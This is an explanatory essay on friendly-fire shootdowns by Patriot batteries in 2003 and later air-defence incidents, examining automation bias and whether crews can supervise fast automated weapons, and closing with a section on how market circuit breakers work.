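Exercises had already shown that Patriot could endanger friendly aircraft. UPI describes a 1988 exercise, Green Flag, in which the organisers jammed both radios and IFF (identification friend or foe). When friendly fighters strayed into zones reserved for missiles, Patriot batteries "fired on" them half the time. With IFF working again, the figure fell to 6 per cent. Crews therefore depended heavily on IFF to avoid such mistakes.

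A simulation presented in 1995 tested whether waiting would help when IFF failed. Friendly aircraft that left their expected paths returned to them after 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile aircraft stayed off them for at least 90. Waiting for approval usually means fewer mistaken actions but more missed ones. In this simulation, however, waiting 60 seconds before firing cut the risk of fratricide by 86 per cent without letting any more hostile aircraft through.

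The result holds only for aircraft that behave like the simulated ones, and only when the crew can wait 60 seconds to find out whether the target is a missile. The crew cannot wait that long if it believes a missile is a minute away.

More specific warnings came in the weeks before the invasion. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, was with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait when its screens began to show ballistic missiles that did not exist. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, describes soldiers watching one of them approach until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. According to an internal Army document that Riggs quotes, a battery in Jordan had seen false missiles before the war, but units in Kuwait supporting the Marines had not heard about it.

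### The Tornado

At 23:48 GMT on 22 March 2003 (02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait), a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq, and had just begun to descend towards Ali Al Salem air base.

The fullest official account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, which the rules of engagement allowed against such a missile.

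Several safeguards should have prevented this. The table sets out how each one failed, according to the RAF board.

| Safeguard | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Criteria for classifying missiles | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them |
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The Tornado did not reply, most likely because a power supply had failed |
| Cockpit warning of an IFF fault | It did not cover some power failures, so the crew did not know |
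| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Data link to the battalion | The equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Flight routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
| The crew's own judgement | Training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system |

The Patriot computer counted the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's IFF fault therefore removed the evidence that the aircraft was friendly and also helped cause the computer to classify it as a missile. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

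The missing data link also kept the crew from seeing the wider air picture, in which other units might have identified the Tornado. McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), explains that the link would normally have supplied the Mode 1 codes too, so the crew had to get them some other way and type them in. They could still talk to the battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery, but McCarthy judges that this was too slow to help during an apparent missile attack.

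The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. Their absence may have mattered less than the missing air picture, because a power failure that disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set would also have prevented a Mode 1 reply. The ground crew had checked only Mode 4, and had done so before the engines started. There is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission.

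The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) bases that figure on the aircraft's distance, about 16 miles or a minute's flying time. Covering 16 miles in a minute means flying at 960 miles an hour, well above the speed of sound. That is surprisingly fast for an aircraft on its way to land, so at least one of the numbers must be rough.

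*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a much shorter decision time of less than 10 seconds. Neither source explains the difference, but the two figures may measure different things. For example, a missile might be a minute away when it first appears, while the crew might have only a few seconds left after classifying it and checking IFF.

The board thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have stopped classifying it as a missile as its flight path changed. The crew might have been able to wait for that if they had most of a minute, but with less than 10 seconds they would have had to gamble that the object was not a missile aimed at their own radar. The Times reports that Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground forces during the war, but a crew on the third day of the air campaign could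 not have known that it never would.

An investigation by U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired within the rules and in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command blamed the failure of the Tornado's IFF and found no negligence. The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes because they allowed a crew to fire on a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

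Soon after the shootdown, a British commander, Group Captain Simon Dobb, announced that the Americans had revised Patriot's rules of engagement. According to UPI, he assured his crews there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement".

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired back with an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no one, according to Central Command's statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The RAF board wanted Patriot's criteria narrowed to the threats known to exist in Iraq.

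It is unclear how close the battery came to firing. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes the lock as preparation for a launch and credits the pilot with averting disaster. UPI cites a Washington Post report that the crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode. If so, nobody was at the controls to veto a shot, even though the battery was nominally under human supervision.

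According to the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile system. If so, the pilot made the same kind of mistake as those who shot down the Tornado. Even without an automatic weapon, someone who appears to be under attack and has only seconds to identify a threat can get it wrong and fire in self-defence.

Pilots had reason to be nervous about the Patriot batteries. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16* quotes the military analyst Benjamin Lambeth on aircrews who had to manoeuvre hard, release decoys and make frantic radio calls to break Patriot radar locks. Nathan White, a Navy pilot, wrote home about steering clear of the batteries.

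### The F/A-18

On the night of 2 April, White was near Karbala in central Iraq, flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Patriot batteries in the area were protecting the Army's advance towards Baghdad, and intelligence officers had predicted heavy missile attacks, possibly with chemical warheads.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby as a precaution. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any launch.

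Central Command published a summary of its investigation in December 2004. A battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command post, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the same apparent missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made both batteries and the command post increasingly confident that they were tracking a missile.

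According to the summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command post then ordered the threatened battery "to launch status", and two missiles left their launchers. White radioed that he could see two missiles. About six seconds later they hit his aircraft and killed him.

Agreement between the two batteries and the command post was weaker evidence than it seemed. Requiring two relays to agree reduces false trips only if the relays err independently. The batteries had the same type of radar, and the command post was working partly from their reports, so a single weakness could mislead all three. Riggs' sources say the symbol on the screen indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, which made it look more credible than any false track the crew had seen.

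The same sources say the crew could have pressed a key to check whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The Patriots launched before anyone checked.

### Where the accounts differ

In Hawley's 2017 account, by contrast, the missile was a false track. The officer in charge at the command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready" only as preparation, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker and, since there was no missile, found White's aircraft.

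| Question | Central Command's summary | Hawley (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| What was on the screen? | A real aircraft, mistaken for a missile | A false track caused by interference |
| What did the order mean? | The command post needed to launch quickly | The officer wanted only to prepare |
| What did investigators want done? | No disciplinary action | An Army board recommended a reprimand |

The answers about discipline may both be right, since commanders could have declined to follow the board's recommendation. The other differences are harder to resolve. Hawley's own 2007 report states that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which is closer to Central Command's version. Riggs found that none of the battalion's data recorders had been working, so investigators had to reconstruct the events without them.

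The summary's wording is compatible with Hawley's explanation of the order. According to the summary, the command post ordered the battery to launch status, and the staff broke the procedures for doing so. It contains no mention of an order to fire. The Washington Post paraphrased this as an order to launch two missiles, which goes further than the words NBC News quotes. Hawley had access to the investigators and their reports, but he was explaining the officer's intention years later.

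The proposed reprimand was for failing to destroy the missiles in flight, which Patriot crews can do by sending a command. Hawley thought the criticism relied on hindsight. If White radioed soon after the launch, the officer had little more than six seconds to realise that the missiles were flying, doubt a track that three groups had confirmed, and order the missiles destroyed.

### How the second look failed

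Putting the launchers on standby was a reasonable idea. It put people back in the loop while keeping the rest of the automation, because a system that would have fired unless someone stopped it now needed a person to act first. But the effect of that action depended on a setting the officer had either forgotten or did not know about.

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
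| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fire when a person authorises the shot |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fire at a qualifying target unless the crew stop them |

In semi-automatic mode, an order to bring the launchers to ready only prepares them, because someone still has to authorise the shot. In automatic mode, the same order makes the system fire if a supposed missile is already on the screen, so the precaution had turned an order to prepare into an approval to shoot.

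This assumes Hawley is right about the officer's intention. If the command post meant to fire, the explanation is simpler. People looked again, saw the same wrong symbol and believed it. Either way, adding a human step did not save White. It let people withhold fire but gave them no better evidence about what they were firing at.

According to Riggs' sources, officers at a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the other F/A-18 change on their screen that night from an unknown object into a ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, but they were further from the apparent threat and took the time to examine the flight data. They caught the mistake and held their fire, and the aircraft returned safely to the carrier.

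The following day, the screen of the battery that had shot down White showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery's officers had lost contact with the command post and had the authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

These accounts come from unnamed soldiers, so they are weaker evidence than the official findings. They suggest that human approval worked when the crew had time to check and a reason to doubt the screen. Keeping launchers on standby may have helped give the southern battery that time, although Riggs does not say how its launchers were set. The officers who refused to fire at 15 apparent missiles had learned from White's death to doubt the system, but if even one of those missiles had been real, holding fire could have led to many casualties.

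### Firing authority moves to the Air Force

The standby rule had left the decision to fire within the Patriot battalion. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force ordered that only its own controllers could authorise a shot, even in self-defence. These controllers saw more of the air picture but were further from the battery.

Bertuccelli's rough figures show why Hawley thought this was often too slow against ballistic missiles. A short-range Iraqi Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes. Detecting the launch took about 20 seconds, verifying and identifying the target took 10 to 60, and preparing the interceptor took another 20:

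time used before launch = 20 + (10 to 60) + 20 = 50 to 100 seconds

That leaves 80 to 190 seconds for both the interceptor's flight and the Air Force's approval. Approval might come in time if the Air Force answered promptly over a working link. A crew could easily run out of time if it detected the missile late or had to relay its request by radio, as the crew that shot down the Tornado would have done. These estimates come from a student's presentation, but they support Hawley's "often" better than they would support "always".

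The order would probably have prevented the loss of the Tornado, if Air Force controllers had recognised it as an aircraft returning home. It also exposed troops to any missile that arrived before the controllers answered, though no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017, according to Hawley.

### One flight in 20,000 or one shot in five

How dangerous Patriot was to friendly aircraft depends on how one counts. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, in the 30 days of the campaign, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft:

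41,000 / 2 = 20,500 sorties for each aircraft shot down

US Patriot units also engaged nine Iraqi missiles, so the share of their engagements that were fratricides was:

2 / (9 + 2) = 18 per cent

A pilot about to take off would care most about the risk per sortie, which was about 0.005 per cent. The 18 per cent is more relevant to a crew about to fire, because it indicates how often a Patriot shot was aimed at a friendly aircraft.

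The two figures differ because real missiles were rare, with about 4,600 friendly flights for every missile engaged. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very small error rate makes mistakes a large share of the shots. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, only 0.2 per cent of its engagements would have been fratricides. Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy attacks of that kind.

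With only nine real missiles to engage, Patriot could have shot down no more than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 sorties if such aircraft were to make up just 1 per cent of its targets. Its actual rate was about 22 times higher. Better identification would help to lower that rate, as would a rule that made crews more suspicious of apparent missiles when few real ones were arriving.

Two shootdowns are too few to estimate the rate per sortie or per engagement precisely. If such mistakes occur independently, the true rates could be anywhere from about one in 170,000 to one in 6,000 sorties, and from about 2 to 52 per cent of engagements. Sorties also measure exposure imperfectly, since some flights never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several.

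Counting only shots makes the equipment look more accurate than it was. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, almost none of which led to a launch. Crews, commanders or the system itself must have rejected the rest, so the 18 per cent covers only the mistakes they missed.

Some critics, including Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriot was firing at aircraft at all when no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war. Coyle raised the question with UPI, and an unnamed Pentagon official said crews could have screened out aircraft as targets. But the system had classified both aircraft as missiles, so a ban on shooting at aircraft would have protected them only if Patriot could distinguish aircraft from missiles.

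### The Defense Science Board's verdict

The Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board (2005) to review Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is classified, but the published summary identifies three shortfalls.

The encrypted form of IFF, Mode 4, "performed very poorly". Many training exercises had revealed the same problem, and the board was puzzled that it had never been thoroughly repaired. The board pointed out that with 41,000 flights and about 60 Patriot fire units, batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen. It recommended fixing Mode 4 and giving returning aircraft safe flight corridors.

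Patriot crews also knew too little about what was around them. Air-defence systems lacked the communication links and the ability to share and match their tracks routinely, although commanders tended to assume that they did so. A battery could be "very much alone", connected to little except its battalion, and sometimes only weakly to that.

The third shortfall was that the way Patriot operated did not suit the war it was in. The system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In October 2004, the Army's research laboratory had also blamed misplaced trust in automation.

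All three shortfalls contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The loss of the F/A-18 fits the third shortfall best. If Hawley is right that the track was false, a better IFF system might not have helped, because there would have been no aircraft at that position to answer a challenge.

The board still judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight successful interceptions and one probable, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. Riggs cites Army commanders who said the first interception protected an assembly area with about 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

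This is good evidence that Patriot worked against the missiles Iraq fired, but those were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had. Nine is also a small sample. A system that stopped three missiles in four would still stop nine in a row about one time in 13.

Neither of the mistaken shots stopped a missile, and several of the failures behind them, such as the missing codes and the broad criteria, had nothing to do with how fast Patriot could fire. Patriot's success therefore does not show that the shootdowns were necessary for it. Delay is a harder trade-off, because a crew that waits longer to identify a target also waits longer when the target is a missile.

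The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training. The standby order had given people more control within days, but they were still relying on the old displays and training when they brought the launchers to ready.

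## Can a crew supervise a weapon that acts within seconds?

After Patriot shot down the Tornado in March 2003, commanders relied on people to take a second look before any launch. A second look helps only if the crew can recognise the machine's mistakes in the time available. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In 2004 he asked the Army Research Laboratory how operators could be vigilant at the right moment.

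A team under Hawley spent that summer and autumn reading the investigators' documents, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train. Vane already had a detailed account of the two shootdowns, but he wanted to know how Patriot units had become almost certain to make such mistakes.

### The Army laboratory's explanation

The team traced the errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The first cause was what Hawley calls *undisciplined automation*, in which designers automate functions without considering what work remains for the crew. This left Patriot crews mainly to watch the computer and overrule it when it was wrong. Designers and testers paid little attention to whether people could do this or how to train them for it.

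Hawley and colleagues describe the change as one from operator to supervisor. Operators who select and track each target know the situation because the work requires it. Supervisors have to make a separate effort to follow events, and their skills fade because they rarely use them.

Several operational tests had also shown that Patriot's software could misclassify the objects it was tracking. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later versions. They assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. The test results did not reach operator training or procedures, and crews went on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

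Their training gave them little reason to doubt it. Units practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, by repeating a fixed routine until they could do it well. Inspectors graded the same routine, so crews and commanders took a good score to mean they were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

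The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the battery's control cabin and the battalion command post, where crews decide whether to fire. Patriot's apparent success in 1991 did much to shape the prevailing culture, which encouraged "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

This explanation fits the loss of the Tornado well, and the RAF board of inquiry separately reached a similar view of the crew's training. But it cannot show how much each cause contributed. Crews with the same training and culture also successfully engaged nine real missiles, and the laboratory had no better-trained crews to compare them with.

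Hawley also had a theory before the investigation began. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning the Army about automated air defence, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. But Hawley acknowledges that specialists in his field are much better at predicting what kinds of error people will make than how many they will make or when.

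### When approval adds nothing but delay

Hawley concludes that an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. In semi-automatic mode, an operator who approves every recommendation lets through every mistake the system would have made in automatic mode.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the crew. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, and the crew fails to catch one such mistake in ten. If the crew's failures are independent of the software's, the battery fires on:

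1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 friendly aircraft in 10,000

If the crew never catches the software's mistakes, the figure is still one in 1,000, and the approval step only costs time.

Hawley argues that crews who have learned only routines handle unusual situations as badly as Patriot's brittle software does. Rote training therefore leaves them least reliable when the software most needs checking.

US policy did little to prevent this. It required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the phrase. According to Hawley, officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

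Hawley's claim, taken literally, is too strong even for 2003, when officers at the battery south of Karbala caught at least one of the system's mistakes. It is better read as a warning that a mode's name is a poor guide to how much protection the crew provides.

### Evidence on people who monitor machines

Experiments on monitoring began with a problem much like Vane's. During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth tried to find out why. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours, one step each second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped a double step, which it did twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later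 half-hour.

A Patriot crew has far less to keep it alert. About 60 fire units engaged nine missiles in 30 days, so a unit would wait an average of 200 days to engage one (60 × 30 / 9). But lost vigilance only partly explains the two shootdowns, because the crews saw the symbols on their screens and failed to notice that they were wrong.

*Automation bias*, relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, is closer to what happened. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although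 the gauges contradicted it.

Professionals seem to resist bad advice better, but they still sometimes follow it. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviews studies largely from health care. Wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. In studies that recorded answers before and after the advice, clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases.

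Patriot operators could well wrongly accept a computer's advice more often than doctors do. A doctor can examine the patient and form an opinion before seeing the advice, whereas the operators have only seconds to decide and know the aircraft only through the system they are supposed to be checking.

More automation also makes it harder for people to recover when it fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. As machines did more of the work, people had a lighter workload and performed better in normal conditions, but they understood less of the situation and performed worse when the machine failed. The harm was most likely when the machine selected actions as well as analysing information. Patriot does both, classifying objects and preparing the shots.

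Recovery also takes time. The drivers needed almost three seconds to take over from an automated car, even though they could see the road as soon as they looked up. A Patriot crew must work out from symbols what each aircraft has been doing and where it came from. Hawley interprets Vane's "one minute of panic" as the crew's scramble to do this. The crew that shot down the Tornado may have had less than 10 seconds.

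None of these experiments tested trained crews with real weapons, so their percentages do not apply to Patriot crews. But their results match laboratory findings that people are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right.

### USS Vincennes: correct data and a wrong decision

People can also misidentify a target when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The captain approved the shot because he believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter about to attack.

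The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what the crew remembered with the ship's recorded data. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and picking up speed. The recordings showed it climbing steadily, as an airliner would after take-off, and answering IFF challenges with a civilian code. One operator had reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still pointed at the airport, where it picked up another aircraft's reply.

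The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. This was much longer than the Patriot crew had before firing on the Tornado, but the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The inquiry thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. The crew expected an attack and read new information as confirming it.

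On the Vincennes, the computer had the correct data and a person had to approve firing, but the ship still fired when it should not have. A rule requiring human approval would not have prevented this, because the crew already followed one. In the Patriot case, by contrast, people believed a computer that was wrong.

The ship's equipment was also partly at fault. It showed altitude as a number on a small screen, so an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. A display that showed whether altitude was rising or falling might have prevented the mistake, although a crew convinced it was under attack could have misread that too.

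The Patriot programme made little use of the Vincennes case. Hawley reviewed 20 years of the programme's human-factors documents and found no mention of the ship, even though the shootdown had been widely discussed and the ship's weapon system worked in a similar way to Patriot.

### The argument over more operator control

The Defense Science Board recommended greater operator control and, to support it, wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with unannounced surprises. The Army laboratory had made similar recommendations a month earlier. It wanted soldiers to be the ultimate decision-makers, and accepting the computer's recommendation without question did not count as making the decision.

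By 2017 Hawley was less hopeful. He wrote that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and that he was no longer sure what adequate training would be. He described Patriot as stuck in a "dangerous middle ground", where the automation was not reliable enough to run unsupervised and people could not be relied on to supervise it.

The board's remedy is partly compatible with Hawley's doubts. More operator control can help if the operators have enough time, independent information and expertise. Without these, it gives them more opportunities to approve a mistake or withhold a shot they should have taken.

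The main dispute is whether the Army can produce that expertise. Some organisations do manage dangerous work with few errors. Hawley's examples include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. Their staff remain wary even when things are going well. But they also get constant practice with real traffic, reactors or aircraft, whereas a Patriot crew may go through a whole deployment without seeing a missile.

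Hawley also warns against too little trust. Operators who doubt the system may supervise it so closely that it cannot respond in time to a mass attack. Suppose 20 ballistic missiles arrive together from 300 kilometres away, and a crew takes 10 seconds to check each one:

20 × 10 = 200 seconds

The missiles land about 240 seconds after launch. On the rough figures given earlier, detecting them and preparing the interceptors would take another 40 seconds, which leaves no time for the interceptors to fly. A crew in this position would do better to let the system fire by itself.

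Crews also have more reason to trust the system in a mass attack than they did in 2003, when real missiles were rare. Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it. This is sensible but demanding, because a crew that has learned to be suspicious over several quiet weeks would have to recognise within seconds that a mass attack has begun.

### What changed in Patriot, and what later tests found

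*Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the most direct change to the controls, a feature called Weapon Safe. Like putting the launchers on standby, it prevents automatic launches, but it requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. If Hawley is right that the officer who brought the launchers to ready in 2003 only wanted to prepare, Weapon Safe would have prevented the loss of the F/A-18. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down believed the symbol on their screen and meant to fire.

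The Army also changed who makes the decision. Hawley reports that it came to accept that two people in a cabin could no longer run an engagement alone. It tried out a larger command post at battalion level, modelled on the operations room of an Aegis cruiser, where more people could compare information before firing. That might help a battery as isolated as the one that shot down the Tornado, but it does not guarantee a correct decision, since the crew of the Vincennes worked in such a room and still shot down an airliner by mistake.

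In 2006 the Army tested the new command post together with software meant to fix many of the faults found in 2003. Simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The system dropped tracks or matched them wrongly, connections failed, and crews made many of the same mistakes as before.

The unit had not met its training objectives before the test, so the results do not separate the effect of the software from that of poor preparation. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the new software than the existing standard provided. According to Hawley, the request to release the software mostly left out these problems.

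Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to their training courses and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses had not become much longer and that most changes were additions to old material.

One experiment suggests that better training was possible. The laboratory and the Army's air-defence school built a demonstration course around *deliberate practice*, or repeated work on difficult cases under expert instructors. Armed Forces Journal reports good results with soldiers from a Patriot unit, though the article gives no figures and its author had helped run the project. Units could later buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the laboratory considered more important.

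Operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, and the Army's personnel system often moves them on before then. A unit can therefore train its people well and still send an inexperienced crew into combat.

After a later test, J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, said that Patriot needed more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in software tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He gave no error rates, so it is unclear whether the errors had become rarer.

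### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group, had been attacking the ships with drones and anti-ship missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the aircraft for missiles.

Both crew members of the first aircraft ejected before the cruiser's missile hit, and they survived. About a minute later, another missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second F/A-18. The cruiser targeted a third aircraft but did not fire, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

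Public accounts of the Navy's investigation do not specify which mode the ship's combat system was in. But the investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision, which suggests that a person approved them. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes their finding that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The investigators also criticised crew members for failing to notice warning signs or voice concerns, and for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's equipment.

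That equipment was in poor condition. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of what went wrong:

| Source of information | Problem |
|---|---|
| IFF | It was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know |
| Data link with other units | It had failed repeatedly in the preceding days and hours |
| The ship's main radar | The crew had reduced its coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
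| Radar aircraft overhead | Its radar had faults |
| Calls to cease fire | The crew ignored them or did not hear them |

Several of these failures resemble those behind the loss of the Tornado. In both cases, IFF failed without the knowledge of the people relying on it, and a poor data link cut them off from units that might have corrected them. The Tornado's IFF fault was probably in the aircraft, whereas the Gettysburg's was in the ship. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships.

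The cruiser's crew also had little recent practice with the rest of the group. In the 45 days before the incident, the Gettysburg had spent only seven with the carrier and its escorts. Its crew was responsible for the group's air defence but had taken no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen earlier that night. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists this lack of joint training among the causes, along with a "lack of forceful backup", meaning people on the cruiser did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

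The investigators judged the captain against all the information available on the ship, which is a demanding standard for someone who has only part of it in mind. They acknowledged that the captain had lost track of the situation and that the crew could not help. Hawley had objected to the proposed reprimand in 2003 on similar grounds. In the captain's case, however, the investigators found that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown, so their criticism does not rest only on what he should have realised in the last few seconds.

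The Navy relieved the captain of command about a month later. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system and begun 15 training initiatives. No public test has yet shown whether crews now make fewer such errors.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 Gulf fighting

Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US Air Force F-15Es on the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time, so the defenders had to tell friendly aircraft from several kinds of threat.

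A fighter may have shot down the three US F-15Es over Kuwait, although the phrase "air defences" suggests a missile battery. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites press reports that one Kuwaiti pilot fired three missiles and hit all three aircraft. If so, the shootdowns did not involve a crew supervising an automatic weapon. The US military has not confirmed this account, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three losses as friendly fire without giving a cause.

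Another case followed on 4 December, when a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz and its pilot ejected. A preliminary US investigation attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). It is unclear from the finding whether the other crew misread their instruments or the instruments gave false readings.

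## How do market circuit breakers work, and why are they automatic?

A market circuit breaker stops trading automatically when prices fall too far or too fast. It acts quickly to give people time during the halt to find out what has happened, decide what their shares are worth and place new orders. A relay that trips has dealt with the fault, and an interceptor that hits its target has dealt with the missile, but a trading halt leaves the problem for people to solve.

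They need that time because computers can move prices much faster than people can follow. A share price can collapse before anyone has looked for a reason.

A needless halt also does far less harm than a mistaken missile launch. Investors have to wait, and some miss a trade they wanted, but trading usually resumes within minutes. Exchanges can therefore accept many more false alarms than a Patriot crew can. In 2025 US exchanges paused trading in individual stocks 10,763 times, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026).

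### How selling can feed on itself

An exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of orders to buy and sell that it has not yet matched. Suppose the last trade in a stock was at $40 and these are the buyers' orders:

| Price offered | Shares wanted |
|---|---|
| $39.90 | 1,000 |
| $39.80 | 1,000 |
| $39.50 | 500 |
| $39.00 | 200 |

Someone who immediately sells 500 shares gets $39.90 for each. Someone who sells 2,500 uses up the first three rows and gets only $39.50 for each of the last 500. *Liquidity* is the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much, and this stock has enough of it for the small seller but not for the large one.

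The large sale can set off others. Many investors place *stop-loss orders*, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. If someone has a stop-loss order for 200 shares at $39.60, the large sale triggers it, and those shares go to the last buyer at $39.00. That lower price may trigger more stop-loss orders. Each investor has taken a sensible precaution, as did the operators of the Spanish power plants with sensitive voltage protection, but together the orders drive the price down.

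New buyers normally refill the order book. CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchange, says traders sometimes replace their orders so quickly that even a thin book can absorb heavy trading. The danger comes when buyers stop placing new orders, either because they are alarmed or because they already hold as much as they can afford to risk.

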